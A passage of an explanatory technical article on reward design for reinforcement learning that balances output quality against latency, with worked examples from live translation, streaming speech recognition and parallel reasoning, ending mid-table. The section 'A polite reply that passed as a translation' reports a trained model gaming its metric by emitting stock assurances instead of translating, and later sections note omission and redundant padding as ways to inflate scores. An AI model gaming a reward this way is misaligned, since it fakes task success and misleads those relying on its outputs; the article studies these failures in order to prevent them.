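# Designing rewards that trade quality against latency when training language models by reinforcement learning

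## What is trained and what is traded

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring outputs the model has produced and making the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is a single number, called the reward. For many uses, the reward only has to reflect how good the output is, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right. For other uses, speed matters too. Even an accurate live translation does little for the listener if it arrives ten seconds after the speaker has moved on, and an instant but wrong one does harm. For such uses, the designer builds the reward from measurements of quality and latency (how long the user waits for output). How the designer combines them largely determines what model training produces.

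The running example here is live translation. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (Ouyang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that trades quality against latency to train a model that translates long recordings as the sound comes in. Streaming speech recognition has to produce a transcript while people are still talking, and *Low-Latency LLM-Based Streaming Multi-Talker ASR with Verifiable Rewards* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a recogniser for a wearable device both for accuracy and for starting each speaker's turn promptly. Spoken assistants can do part of their reasoning during the user's question. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewarded correct answers that left little reasoning for after the question ended. Reasoning models write out intermediate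 steps before they answer, so length stands in for time. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained one to be accurate while keeping to a length stated in the prompt. Routers, which pass each request to one of several models, can learn from the same kind of reward. The reward in *OrcaRouter* (2026) is a quality score minus penalties for cost, latency and failures.

### Translating before the sentence ends

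Simultaneous translation produces text in one language while the source in another is still arriving. Caglayan, Ive and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Visual Context*, compare it to the work of a human interpreter, who weighs how much context a reliable translation needs against how long the listener has to wait. In *SeqPO-SiMT* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the source sentence arrives in chunks of a few words. After each chunk, the model receives the source text and its own translation so far, and either adds to the translation or waits. In one example, the first chunk is "Despite the pouring", and the model writes only the Chinese for "despite". After the next chunk, "rain, hikers kept", it can translate the rain and the hikers.

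To translate "The bark of the old tree was wet" into German, a system must decide whether "bark" means the noise of a dog (*das Bellen*) or the skin of a tree (*die Rinde*), an ambiguity that Xu and colleagues also use. Even the German for "the" depends on this choice. A system that writes at once has to guess. Waiting four more words, until "tree", gets both words right but delays the translation by about 1.2 seconds, based on the estimate of about 0.3 seconds per word for a human speaker in *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Neubig and colleagues, 2016). The guess is also hard to take back. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2023) notes that IWSLT, an evaluation campaign for speech translation, does not let systems change a segment they have already committed.

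Gu and colleagues treated the time needed to generate words as negligible, on the order of milliseconds, which was reasonable for the small networks of 2016. Wang and colleagues, who use a seven-billion-parameter model, list its computational demands as a serious obstacle to live use, so the delay now includes computation time as well as time spent waiting for the speaker.

The simplest systems fix the timing by rule. Under the wait-k rule, the system reads k words, then alternates between writing one word and reading one. Wang and colleagues used a rule that also depends on the output. The system reads a fixed number of words, generates several candidate continuations, and writes only the opening that enough of them share. Rules take little effort to set up and adjust, but wait-k delays an unambiguous word just as long as an ambiguous one like "bark".

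Another route is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of when to write and what to write. Few human-made examples exist in the right form, so researchers synthesise them. Ouyang and colleagues argue that both usual methods are flawed: tools that match words across the two languages ignore the future context that good timing depends on, and language models that cut the source into translatable pieces do so erratically. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct schedule, because it only scores finished attempts. In practice, it follows supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 40,000 synthetic examples before applying the reward, because the base model could not do the task at all.

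### From sampled attempts to an update

A training step starts with one input, such as a source sentence. The model translates it several times, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the attempts differ in wording and timing. A rollout is one complete attempt with a record of when each part appeared, and the rollouts for the same input form a group. A quality scorer, which may be an automatic metric or another model, rates each translation, and a simple calculation gives its latency. A formula combines the two into a reward. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable.

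The reward has to be one number because of this last operation. For each rollout, the algorithm computes the direction to move the parameters that would make the rollout more likely, then multiplies that direction by a number. The number's sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. A pair such as "quality 85, seven words behind" has no sign, so someone must first decide how many points of quality a word of delay is worth.

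Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work discussed here, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where its purpose was to improve a model's mathematics. It judges each rollout against the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the reward of the rollout. The table applies the formula to four invented rollouts, with quality on a scale of 0 to 100 and two different charges for delay.

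| Rollout | Quality | Words behind | Reward, 2 points per word | Advantage | Reward, 4 points per word | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 3 | 77 | +1.4 | 71 | +1.67 |
| B | 85 | 7 | 71 | +0.2 | 57 | −0.93 |
| C | 79 | 5 | 69 | −0.2 | 59 | −0.56 |
| D | 65 | 1 | 63 | −1.4 | 61 | −0.19 |

With a penalty of two points per word, the mean reward is 70. The four rewards differ from it by 7, 1, −1 and −7. The squares of these differences average 25, so the standard deviation is 5, and dividing the differences by 5 gives the advantages. If the penalty is doubled and the translations stay the same, training most strongly discourages rollout B, the best translation in the group, and barely discourages D, a poor translation delivered fast.

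Because the advantage is relative, the advantages in a group add up to zero. Some rollouts therefore gain probability even when all of them are bad, unless they are equally bad. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 70.7, 70.1, 69.9 and 69.3 would produce the same advantages as the first case in the table, though the differences between them are a tenth as large and may be noise in the scorer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards inputs on which the rollouts hardly vary. It also reports a proposal to drop the division. The drawback is that questions the model nearly always fails then count for less, even though a rare success on one can be a valuable signal.

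If all the rewards in a group are equal, there is nothing to learn from it, and the formula divides by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, as in *OR Else* (2026), or discard the group, as Pan and colleagues did. *OR Else* also points out that the definition of the standard deviation matters a little. Statistical software often divides the summed squares by one less than the number of values. For the first case in the table, that gives a standard deviation of 5.77 and an advantage of 1.21 for rollout A, instead of the table's 1.4.

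Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, Ouyang and colleagues 16 per speech segment, Pan and colleagues eight, and Xu and colleagues five. The mean and spread of only five rewards are rough estimates, so a single training step can easily move the model in the wrong direction, and training relies on many steps to average out the errors.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. In live translation, the decision to wait after "bark" therefore gets the same credit as the last word of the sentence. Nobody has to identify the good waits, but a good wait in a bad translation becomes less likely along with everything else in it. It takes many groups for the pattern to emerge that rollouts with that wait tend to score better.

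Xu and colleagues chose GRPO over PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, to save memory. PPO trains an additional model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. They thought quality and latency would each need a critic, which would take more memory than they could spare. GRPO uses the group mean in place of a critic, which requires only a few extra rollouts.

### The pull back to the starting model

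Most of these systems add a term to the objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. During training, they compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The KL penalty is this divergence times a coefficient, usually written β.

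Xu and colleagues set the penalty for each step of the translation to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. If the trained model gives a piece of text four times the probability that the reference model gives it, the logarithm is about 1.39. They set β to 0.02 for English to Chinese, which makes the penalty about 0.03, and to 0.1 for Chinese to English, which makes it about 0.14. Both are small compared with the differences in reward within a group, which are typically a unit or more, but the penalty applies at every step.

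The penalty is useful because scorers are incomplete. A model that has been through supervised training already writes fluent sentences in the right format, but scorers leave much of this unchecked. Without a penalty, training can erode any of it for a slightly higher reward. The penalty discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out, because a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it.

The strength of the penalty is hard to compare across papers. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04, Ouyang and colleagues at 0.01 and Pan and colleagues at 0.1, but they estimate the divergence in different ways and their rewards are on different scales. Some papers omit the penalty altogether, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for mathematical reasoning with software tools.

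### Better, or only different

Of the four rollouts in the table, A has higher quality and lower latency than C, so no exchange rate between quality and time could justify preferring C. In any pair drawn from A, B and D, one rollout has higher quality and the other has lower latency, so the choice between them depends on the exchange rate. These three form the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither quality nor latency can improve without the other getting worse.

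Whole systems can be plotted the same way, with average quality on one axis and average latency on the other. Training can move a model along the front, making it faster but worse or slower but better, which a designer could often have done by changing a parameter such as the k in wait-k. Training can also move the front itself, so that quality at a given delay is higher than before.

Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, reports that reinforcement learning moved the quality-latency front in English speech recognition. The recogniser has a setting for how far the text runs behind the audio, and Zheng compared the model before and after training at four values of this setting. At 480 milliseconds, the word error rate fell from 8.24% to 7.84%, and the median wait after the end of a word fell from 1.15 to 1.04 seconds. At 80 milliseconds, the tightest setting, the error rate fell from 10.91%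 to 8.76% and the wait hardly changed. Error and median wait were both lower at all four settings, which is much better evidence than a gain at one, because the old model might have matched a single result at a different setting.

### From a separate controller to the language model

Reinforcement learning for live translation is older than large language models; Ouyang and colleagues trace it to work from 2014. The system of Gu and colleagues, published at a conference in 2017, set the pattern for the reward. It combined an ordinary neural translation model, trained on full sentences and then frozen, with a small network called the agent. At each step, the agent received the translation model's proposed next word and some of that model's internal state, then either accepted the word (WRITE) or rejected it and took in another source word (READ).

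Its reward was the sum of a quality term and a delay term. The quality term was the gain in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from each newly written word, and at the end the score of the whole sentence. The delay term penalized the agent when it waited for more words in a row, or read a larger share of the sentence on average before writing, than the designers' targets allowed. For each sentence, the designers sampled five sequences of actions and reinforced the better ones. The agents learned to approach their delay targets, and agents with tighter targets had lower BLEU scores.

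Caglayan and colleagues tried the method on translation from English into German and French, could not find settings that were stable across both, and left reinforcement learning out of their main experiments. Training the agent separately from the translator also had a drawback. Gu and colleagues expected a translator trained only on complete sentences to handle fragments imperfectly, and their training could not correct this because the reward updated only the agent.

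In current systems, the language model both translates and decides when to wait, which it does by producing an empty output for a chunk. The same parameters govern timing and wording, so the reward changes both. This lets training find phrasings that suit an early start, such as ones that keep the word order of the source. It also removes a safeguard that the 2016 system had. In that system, pressure for speed could make the separate agent accept a word too soon, but it could not change what the translation model proposed. In current systems, that pressure can change the words themselves, limited only by the KL penalty and by what the quality scorer can detect.

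## Measuring quality and latency

If the quality scorer rates a bad translation highly, training makes that translation more probable. How easily this happens depends mostly on how many outputs count as correct. An arithmetic problem has one answer, a stretch of speech has a handful of acceptable transcripts, and a sentence can have hundreds of good translations.

### Exact checks and word error rate

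When a question has a single right answer, a short program can check it. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to split its reasoning on maths problems into threads that run at the same time. A rollout scored one point if its final answer was correct and zero otherwise. This check takes little compute and leaves little room for misjudgement, but it covers only the answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as sound reasoning. It also gives no partial credit. When every rollout in a group is right, they all get the same quality score, and the latency penalty alone determines which ones gain probability.

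Free-form short answers are harder to check by rule, because "the Nile" and "it's the River Nile" are both right. Song and colleagues used fixed rules wherever they could. For open short answers, they used a judge model, which is a language model instructed to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

The usual measure for transcripts is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Zheng used 1 − WER as the quality part of the reward. WER gives every word the same weight. If the speaker says "do not take it with alcohol", leaving out "not" counts as one error in six words, and so does writing "that" for "it". WER also depends on clean-up rules, such as whether "20" matches "twenty". Zheng applied one set of in-house rules to all the systems in the comparison and warns that the results aren't directly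 comparable with published leaderboard entries.

### Learned metrics and judge models

WER is of little use for translation because a good translation may share few words with the reference translation it is compared with. BLEU has a milder form of the same weakness. COMET and MetricX avoid it because they are neural networks trained to predict how human evaluators would rate a translation. They score each translation using the source text and usually a reference. Xu and colleagues used COMET for their reward, while Ouyang and colleagues used MetricX, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

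A score of this kind depends on the reference as well as the metric. To create references for thousands of hours of YouTube speech, Ouyang and colleagues translated the transcripts with a language model, Qwen3-32B. They then discarded weak translations using two automatic quality estimators, including a version of MetricX that needs no reference. The reward therefore partly measures agreement with another model's translations, which were filtered using a metric related to the reward metric.

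Before settling on MetricX, Ouyang and colleagues compared six quality scorers by training a separate model on each, with no latency penalty. The six were COMET, MetricX, Seed-X-RM (a reward model built for translation), M-Prometheus (a multilingual judge model) and two general language models with special prompts. One of these last two, MQM, named after a human scheme for marking translation errors, averaged eight answers from the same model. The other, VIP-LLM, asked a reasoning model whether the translation kept the key information, was accurate and read fluently, and took the majority of four yes-or-no answers.

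The team tested the six trained models on translating ten talks from English into Chinese, using COMET, MetricX, BLEURT (another learned metric) and BLEU. Testing with several metrics matters because a model trained on COMET should score well on COMET even if its translations don't improve. The models trained on MQM, VIP-LLM, MetricX and COMET performed comparably, with the MetricX model slightly ahead on most measures. Human annotators then assessed these four models, and MetricX matched their judgments most closely.

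The prompted judges also take a lot of compute and can give coarse scores. Each training step in the full system produced 512 rollouts. If each contained ten sentences, a judge that answers eight times per sentence would have to answer about 41,000 queries per step. A yes-or-no verdict takes less compute but is coarse, since two acceptable translations of one sentence get the same score even if one is clearly better.

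The finished system, which rewarded speed as well as MetricX scores, improved on the supervised model in COMET, MetricX and BLEURT, but not in BLEU. In one comparison, COMET rose from 0.73 to 0.82 while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 43.4. A fall in BLEU can be harmless, because freer wording overlaps less with the reference. But the three metrics that improved are all networks trained on human ratings, so they may well share weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had Gemini, a large general-purpose model, judge the English–Chinese translations. They concluded that its scores supported the worry about reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

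In a manual comparison of 100 outputs, the trained model was smoother in 28 cases and more faithful to the source in another 10, but it left something out in 6. For example, a source sentence about possible errors in part of a computer program included the reason "as they are grayed out", which the fluent translation dropped. The team suspects that MetricX puts too much weight on fluency. Omission is a particular problem in a system that also rewards speed, because leaving words out makes it easier to keep up with the speaker.

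### A polite reply that passed as a translation

Learned metrics score a sentence or short passage against its counterpart. A model that translates a minute of speech produces continuous text, so a program has to split it and pair each piece with a reference sentence. The usual tool, mwerSegmenter, chooses the splits that give the lowest word error rate against the references. It always produces a pairing, even when the model's output is unrelated to the source.

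When Ouyang and colleagues trained a model with MetricX in the reward, the model learned to exploit it. The model translated "There is a technique element too" as the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored this −0.53, close to a perfect 0. For a longer sentence about a Scrum Master (a role in software teams), the model wrote a string of similar assurances, which scored −0.83.

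The problem arose only because the segmenter paired meaningless text with real references and MetricX gave the pairs high scores. The team replaced the segmenter with SEGALE, which splits the output into sentences and pairs them by meaning. SEGALE can also leave a sentence in the output or the reference unpaired, in which case the sentence gets the worst values available, −25 for quality and ten seconds for latency. This keeps most nonsense away from MetricX, but MetricX is no better at detecting the nonsense that still reaches it.

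### Average Lagging and its length correction

A model can write "Yes, I understand" without hearing the speaker at all. Whether that counts as fast depends on the latency formula.

Early measures were crude. Gu and colleagues built part of their delay term on consecutive wait, the number of source words the system reads between two words of output. As *STACL* (2018) points out, this doesn't register how far behind the system is. Under the wait-k rule with k = 5, a system stays about five words behind for the whole of a 100-word passage, yet its average consecutive wait is only 1.04. *STACL* proposed Average Lagging (AL), which compares the system with an ideal translator who starts with the speaker, writes at a steady rate and finishes with the speaker:

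AL = (1/τ) × the sum of (dᵢ − dᵢ*) for i = 1 to τ

dᵢ* = (i − 1) × |X| / |Y*|

Here dᵢ is the number of source words the system has received when it writes its i-th word, and dᵢ* is the number the ideal translator would have received. |X| is the length of the source and |Y*| is the length of the reference. The sum stops at τ, the first word the system writes after receiving the whole source, because it then has nothing left to wait for. For speech, seconds of audio replace source words.

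Length-Adaptive Average Lagging (LAAL), from Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, changes only the pace of the ideal translator, where |Y| is the length of the system's own output:

dᵢ* = (i − 1) × |X| / max(|Y|, |Y*|)

Suppose the source has ten words and arrives in chunks of two, and the reference also has ten words. After each chunk, one model writes two words of translation and another writes ten words of filler, for a total of 50. The filler model writes its tenth word after receiving two source words. By the AL formula, the ideal translator would have received nine by then, so this word counts as seven words ahead.

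| | Two proper words per chunk | Ten filler words per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 9 | 41 |
| Sum of dᵢ | 50 | 210 |
| Sum of dᵢ* in AL | 36 | 820 |
| AL | 14/9 ≈ 1.6 | −610/41 ≈ −14.9 |
| Sum of dᵢ* in LAAL | 36 | 164 |
| LAAL | 14/9 ≈ 1.6 | 46/41 ≈ 1.1 |

AL puts the filler model almost 15 words ahead of a perfect interpreter. LAAL removes the negative value, because its ideal translator also writes 50 words, but filler still scores as faster than translation. The difference between the two formulas matters a great deal once training is pushing the score down, because each extra filler word per chunk lowers AL by about two, with no limit, whereas LAAL approaches 1 and stays above it.

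The original AL would have given the filler model 1.1 as well, because it set the ideal pace by the system's own output. *SimulEval* (2020), a toolkit for testing such systems on speech, switched to the length of the reference because speech models sometimes stop too early, for example at a long pause. In the ten-word example, a model that writes two words after the first chunk and then stops would have an original AL of −0.5, but gets 1.5 with the reference length. The change corrected the scores of outputs that are too short but let outputs that are too long distort the metric. Papi and colleagues note that early speech systems wrote one word at a time and rarely ran over the reference length before the speaker finished, so this problem went unnoticed for a while.

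AL and LAAL can understate lag in ordinary output too. Papi and colleagues describe a five-second English sentence that a system translated into Spanish, opening with "En primer lugar" where the reference had "Primero". Because of the extra words, the calculation compared the words that followed with later positions in the reference. AL came to 198 milliseconds and LAAL to 707, but the average lag was 846 milliseconds when the team matched the words correctly.

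The choice of formula can also change the size of a reported gain. On Chinese–English news at the lower latency setting, Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning cut AL from 10.18 to 9.29, but LAAL from 12.94 to 9.92. The supervised model's AL is so far below its LAAL because its translations were often longer than the reference, and AL understates the latency of such translations.

### What the lag formulas leave out

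LAAL corrects for the total length of the output but not for how the words are distributed over time. If a model in the ten-word example writes nine words after the first chunk and the tenth at the end, its output is the same length as the reference, so the length correction has no effect and both AL and LAAL are −1.7. The model can't have translated words it hadn't received, so at least some of the nine are guesses.

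The reference length is also a weak point. *Impact of Encoding and Segmentation Strategies on End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2021) warns that splitting text into tokens differently can change AL drastically. If the reference in the example had 12 tokens instead of 10, the lag of the proper translation would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 with no change to the translation itself. This does limited harm when comparing rollouts of the same sentence, since they all share the reference, but it matters more when comparing results across papers or languages.

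Both formulas also assume a constant speaking rate, without pauses. In *Better Late Than Never*, Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such assumptions matter. They used automatic word alignment to estimate a "true latency", the average time between the end of a spoken word and the appearance of its translation. They then checked whether each metric ranked the faster one first in pairs of real systems from IWSLT competitions. Across 4,900 pairs, AL was right 64% of the time and LAAL 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

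The main cause was systems that wrote a few words early and held back most of the translation until the segment ended, rather than the constant-rate assumption. In the test set-up, the audio is already cut into segments, and the model receives a signal at the end of each one and may then finish without further delay. A live system gets no such signal. When the systems that held back were excluded, AL was right for 96% of pairs and LAAL for 99%.

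Polák and colleagues propose a variant, YAAL, that counts only words written before the segment ends. It was right for 98% of pairs, even with the problem systems included. Part of this agreement is built in, because their true latency also excludes the late words. One system had a true latency of 0.9 seconds and a LAAL of 4.9, and a listener who received most of the translation after the sentence ended might find 4.9 the fairer figure. If YAAL were the only penalty used in training, it would favour a model that wrote a few quick words and postponed the rest. The team recommends using it with a test that compares the share of words written before the segment ends with the share expected from the YAAL value. A gap of more than 20 percentage points marks the system as one that mostly waits.

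On long recordings, the latency score needs the same cutting and pairing of sentences as the quality score. Without this step, no metric was right for more than 65% of pairs. LAAL reached 82% with mwerSegmenter, the tool behind the "Yes, I understand" exploit, and 94% with a segmenter that matches words more flexibly and never pairs a word with speech that has yet to come.

### The delay of each recognised word

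In speech recognition, output and input are in the same language, so a program can match each written word to the moment the speaker finished saying it. Zheng builds a metric on this, aligned word emission delay (AWED). For each correctly recognised word,

AWED = audio received when the recogniser finishes writing the word − time at which the spoken word ended

Developers usually quote the recogniser's delay setting as its latency. Zheng measured the actual delay of Voxtral Realtime, the recogniser that the work builds on. At settings of 80, 240, 480 and 960 milliseconds, the median delays were 0.77, 0.93, 1.17 and 1.65 seconds, each 0.69 seconds longer than the setting. The setting therefore ranks the options correctly but leaves out a fixed wait, which makes up about nine tenths of the total delay at the fastest setting. Zheng attributes this wait to hesitation by the model and to the further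 tokens it needs before a word is unambiguous.

A median can hide long delays that irritate users. Zheng averages the delays within each utterance, then reports the median and other quantiles of these averages. At the 80-millisecond setting, one utterance in twenty had an average delay of more than 1.32 seconds. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this threshold to 0.95 seconds, but lowered the median only from 0.77 to 0.75 seconds. The reward also uses the average delay within an utterance, which a few very late words can raise.

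AWED averages delay over matched words only, because a word the recogniser missed was never output and a word it invented was never spoken. A recogniser that immediately output the three easiest words of a sentence and skipped the other twelve would therefore have an excellent AWED. To prevent this, Zheng gives no credit for speed when a rollout matches too few words.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

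AL, AWED and the version of LAAL used in these rewards measure delay by how much of the source has arrived, not by elapsed time. *Thinking Slow about Latency Evaluation for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2019) states the assumption behind such metrics, which is that the only delay that matters comes from the system's decisions to wait for more input. Ouyang and colleagues make the same assumption in training by assigning every word written after a chunk the time at which that chunk ended, however long the model took to write it. This is harmless if the model finishes well before the next chunk arrives, but the assigned times are wrong if it falls behind.

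A model that reasons before it answers has its full input from the start, so nearly all the waiting is computation. Designers usually measure this latency in tokens rather than seconds. A language model writes one token after another, so on a given machine with a steady load, twice as many tokens take about twice as long. The token count is also exact and repeatable, whereas measured time would depend on how many rollouts shared the processors during training, which has little to do with conditions after deployment.

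*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained on computers in many locations, used a reward of this kind, modelled on that of Aggarwal and Welleck:

reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

The prompt states the target in tokens, and α is the weight on the length term. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an answer 500 tokens under the target is penalized as much as one 500 tokens over. The reward trains the model to match the target length, so answers arrive sooner only if the user sets a lower target.

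Song and colleagues count the tokens of reasoning that a spoken assistant writes after the user stops talking. Training reduced the average from 10.44 to 8.99. If the model generates 50 tokens per second, an ordinary speed, this saves about 0.03 seconds, which no user would notice. Their test system also reprocessed all the audio each time the model made a decision. The token count excludes this processing, which they measured separately. They treat comparisons of token counts between different model families as descriptive only.

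More generally, the wait for a finished answer is the sum of several parts:

wait = time in the queue + time to process the prompt + tokens written in sequence × time per token + time spent in tools

A token penalty acts on only one of them. If the model calls a search engine or runs a program, the call may take 40 tokens to write and eight seconds to complete, which is enough time to generate 400 tokens at the speed assumed above. With a token penalty, a model could learn to replace ten seconds of its own reasoning with 20 seconds of tool use. A long prompt delays the first token even if the answer is one word. If the user reads the answer as it appears, the time to the first visible token may matter more than the total time, in which case a penalty on the length of the whole answer targets the wrong quantity. Reasoning that the user never sees does add to the wait for the first visible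 token.

When a model generates text in parallel, the total number of tokens no longer determines latency. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of using about 160,000 tokens on competitive programming problems. Repeatedly checking and refining one solution scored about 0.49, while writing several solutions in parallel and keeping the best scored about 0.45 but took less time. A penalty on total tokens would be about the same for both methods.

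Several teams therefore measure the longest sequence of tokens that must be generated one after another. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes this length as a lower bound on sequential computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include it in the reward in *Parason*. Their model marks parts of its reasoning as branches, which separate workers carry out through tool calls. Some branches handle separate pieces of a problem, and others are alternative attempts at the same piece. The combined reward favors a correct answer, a shorter longest sequence, and the use of both kinds of branch. The team reports an average speed-up of about 1.7 times on competition mathematics, with competitive accuracy.

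Lian and colleagues reward a ratio instead:

acceleration = 1 − longest path / total tokens

Three invented rollouts with the same correct answer show how the measures differ.

| Rollout | Total tokens | Longest path | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Work split among three threads | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| One sequence, with two redundant copies of its last 4,000 tokens in parallel | 14,000 | 6,000 | 0.57 |

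A penalty on total tokens favours the single sequence, although the user waits longer for it than for the split version. A penalty on the longest path favours the split version. The ratio favours the rollout padded with redundant copies, which is no faster than the single sequence and uses more than twice the computation. Lian and colleagues multiply the ratio by 0.5 and cap the resulting bonus at 0.2, while a correct answer earns 1. The cap limits how much a model can gain by padding, but in this example the split and padded rollouts would receive the same bonus.

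They also measured running time. On 50 maths problems, the model took 162 seconds on average when it worked sequentially on one processor and 142 seconds when its threads ran on four. Four times the hardware therefore cut the time by about 12%, a speed-up of 1.14 times. On the full set from which the problems came, the speed-up estimated from the longest path was 1.23 times. They attribute the shortfall to system overhead.

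## Choosing the function that combines the two scores

Once a rollout has a quality score and a latency, a fusion function turns the two into one reward. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

r = q − λl

Here q is quality, l is latency and λ is the weight on latency. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision-making under uncertainty, describes linear weightings as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives. A linear weighting of q and l takes one line of code and has one number to tune, λ.

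### The exchange rate in a weighted sum

The weight λ is an exchange rate between quality and time. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and latency is in seconds, λ = 0.1 means that one second of delay cancels out a quality gain of 0.1. This rate is constant, so an increase in latency from one second to two lowers the reward as much as an increase from nine to ten, although a listener may barely notice the first increase and give up during the other.

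The table scores four invented outputs at four values of λ.

| Output | Quality | Seconds | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −7.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −3.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0.1, B and C tie for first place. At λ = 0.2, C wins. At λ = 1, D wins because it arrives in a fifth of a second, even though it is nearly worthless. An empty output delivered instantly has quality 0 and latency 0, so its reward is 0 for every λ. It beats A, the highest-quality of the four outputs, at λ = 0.2, and it beats all four at λ = 1.

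Two outputs tie when λ equals the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their latency. For A and B this is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. A ranks first when λ is below 0.025, B from 0.025 to 0.1, C from 0.1 to 0.5, and D above 0.5. These ranges are so uneven that a designer who tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would get C twice and D three times, and might conclude that the model can't produce anything better. Values that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, would select each of the four outputs once.

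### Outputs that no weight selects

If the reward is quality − λ × latency, some Pareto-optimal outputs never rank first, whatever the value of λ. Suppose three outputs have quality and latency of (0.5, 1), (0.6, 4) and (0.9, 8). The second is on the Pareto front because neither of the others is both better and faster. It outscores the first only if 0.6 − 4λ > 0.5 − λ, which requires λ < 0.033. It outscores the third only if 0.6 − 4λ > 0.9 − 8λ, which requires λ > 0.075, so no λ ranks it above both.

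On a graph with latency along the bottom and quality up the side, outputs with equal reward lie on a straight line of slope λ. Maximising the reward amounts to sliding this line upwards until it touches the last output. The middle output lies below the line that joins the other two, which passes through 0.67 at four seconds, so the sliding line always touches one of the others last. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined the problem for optimisation in general, and Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*, did so for reinforcement learning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the policies that some weighting makes best a name of their own, the convex hull, to distinguish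 them from the Pareto front. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the trained model.)

Mixing policies removes the limit, as long as only averages matter. *Constructing Stochastic Mixture Policies for Episodic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009) considers policies that choose at random between simpler ones. Suppose a model produces the one-second output four times in seven and the eight-second output three times in seven. Its average latency is four seconds and its average quality is 0.67, compared with 0.6 for the middle output, which is therefore no longer on the front. More generally, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that no policy can beat the mixtures on the convex surface on every objective, because such a policy would be best under some weighting. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*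 (2024) concludes that, if policies may act at random, linear weights are enough to find the whole front. A language model samples its output at random, so it can mix in this way.

Training won't necessarily find a mixture just because one exists. At λ = 0.057, the one-second output, the eight-second output and every mixture of them have the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour four in seven over one in seven. A slightly larger λ always favours the fast output, and a slightly smaller one always favours the slow output. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the corresponding theorem that a linear weighting always has a best solution at a corner of the set, where there is no mixing.

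The user may not care about averages either. As *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses, the usual definition of the Pareto front is based on expected returns, not single outcomes. If live subtitles are useless after five seconds, the mixture fails three times in seven, while the middle output always arrives in time. A rule that gives no reward after five seconds would therefore select the middle output. This rule is one way to enforce a latency budget, and adjusting λ during training is another.

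The problem is milder for a large training set than the three-output example suggests. Each sentence has its own possible translations and its own switching points. As λ rises, a few sentences at a time switch to faster translations, so average latency over thousands of sentences changes gradually even if the latency of each one jumps. The gaps matter most when many inputs have the same structure. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found that functions for combining objectives often fail to approximate the Pareto front accurately, but they tested this in small environments with discrete actions, which are very different from language models.

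### Multiplying quality by speed

GRPO needs only one number per finished rollout, so the function that combines the two scores doesn't have to be a sum. Algorithms that add up rewards step by step are more limited in which functions they can use. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that under a nonlinear function the combined rewards no longer add up over the steps, so the best next action can depend on everything that came before.

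The main alternative is a product:

r = q × s(l)

The speed factor s(l) is close to 1 for a fast output and falls towards 0 as latency grows. The quality score is multiplied by this factor, so the reward can never exceed the quality score, and an output with zero quality gets no reward however fast it is. The next table lists the rewards for the same four outputs with s(l) = exp(−l/T), for three values of the time constant T.

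| Output | Quality | Seconds | T = 8 s | T = 2 s | T = 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
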